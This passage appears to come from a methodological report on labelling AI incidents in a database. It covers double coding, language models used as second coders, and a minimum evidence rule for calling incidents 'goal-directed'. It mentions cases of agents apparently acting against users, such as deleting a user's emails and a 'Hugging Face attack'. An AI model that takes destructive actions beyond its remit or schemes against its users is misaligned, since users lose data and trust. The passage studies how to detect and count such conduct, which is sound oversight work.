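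Publishing disagreements helps with those six incidents. Each coder alone would have reported five goal-directed incidents. Together they can report two agreed and six disputed, so the total by their judgments lies between two and eight. This range shows readers how much the count depends on the choice of coder. The record should keep both original labels and the reasons for them, because a later log may show that one of the coders was right. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar use of the "known" and "potential" labels in GMF, which editors and experts can upgrade or downgrade as they review an incident.

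Double coding can also reduce false labels if the database publishes "goal-directed" only when both coders choose it. The table applies this rule to the earlier 1,000 incidents and adds a rule that requires a minimum amount of evidence. The figures for the evidence rule assume that specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity falls to 50%.

| Rule for publishing the label | Correct labels | False labels | Share correct |
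|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Two coders agree, and their errors are independent | 13 | 2 | 84% |
| Two coders agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false labels | 13 | 25 | 34% |
| One coder with a minimum evidence rule | 10 | 10 | About 50% |

Double coding works well if the coders make unrelated mistakes, but coders of AI incidents often won't. If both read that an agent "went rogue", both may be misled in the same way. The database's maintainers could give them different sources, or remove headlines and commentary before they start. They could also hide the first coder's label from the second.

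Double coding every incident would take a lot of work, most of it on incidents that neither coder finds suspicious. The second coder could instead code only the incidents that the first labeled goal-directed, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, the maintainers could not estimate how many goal-directed incidents the first coder misses.

Language models can provide inexpensive second opinions, but running the same model twice is not double coding. In the observatory's test, the models largely repeated their own scores from one run to the next, and a model that adopts an assumption from a headline will repeat that too. A different model may have learned the same habits from similar text. The maintainers therefore have to measure independence by checking how often two models make the same mistake on incidents with known causes.

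Models are better suited to checks that people would find tedious. Maintainers could have a model label each incident twice, once from the original article and once with words such as "rogue" and "scheming" removed. If the label changes, it depended on the journalist's vocabulary. A model could also look for contradictions within an entry, such as an explanation that mentions injuries when the list of harm types omits them. When the maintainers revise a definition, a model can recode the whole database under both versions, so readers can separate the effect of the new definition from a change in the incidents.

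A minimum evidence rule is the most direct way to limit speculative labels. For example, a database could allow "goal-directed behavior" only if a log or transcript shows the relevant actions in order and at least one indicator is hard to explain as a misreading, a slip or lost context. Under this rule, Yue's email deletions would stay "undetermined" because the screenshots don't show when the model received her messages. The gym booking would also stay "undetermined" unless Andrew supplied the full session. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified in August, after METR described the transcripts, but not in July.

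The assumed figures in the table show a weakness of the rule. The database would publish about 20 goal-directed incidents, which happens to be the true number, but half of them would be mislabeled and ten real ones would be missing. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the labels are correct. The rule should also apply to capability failures. If only goal-directed labels need a transcript, coders will label every poorly documented incident a capability failure, and malfunction will again be the default.

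The rule also gives developers a reason to withhold evidence. A developer that shares its logs can receive a goal-directed label, while one that deletes its logs or refuses to share them will have only "undetermined" incidents. The more secretive developer would then look safer in a table of companies. To counter this, the database should show how many of each developer's incidents nobody could assess, and in how many of those cases the developer had refused a request for the log. These counts should appear beside the developer's labels.
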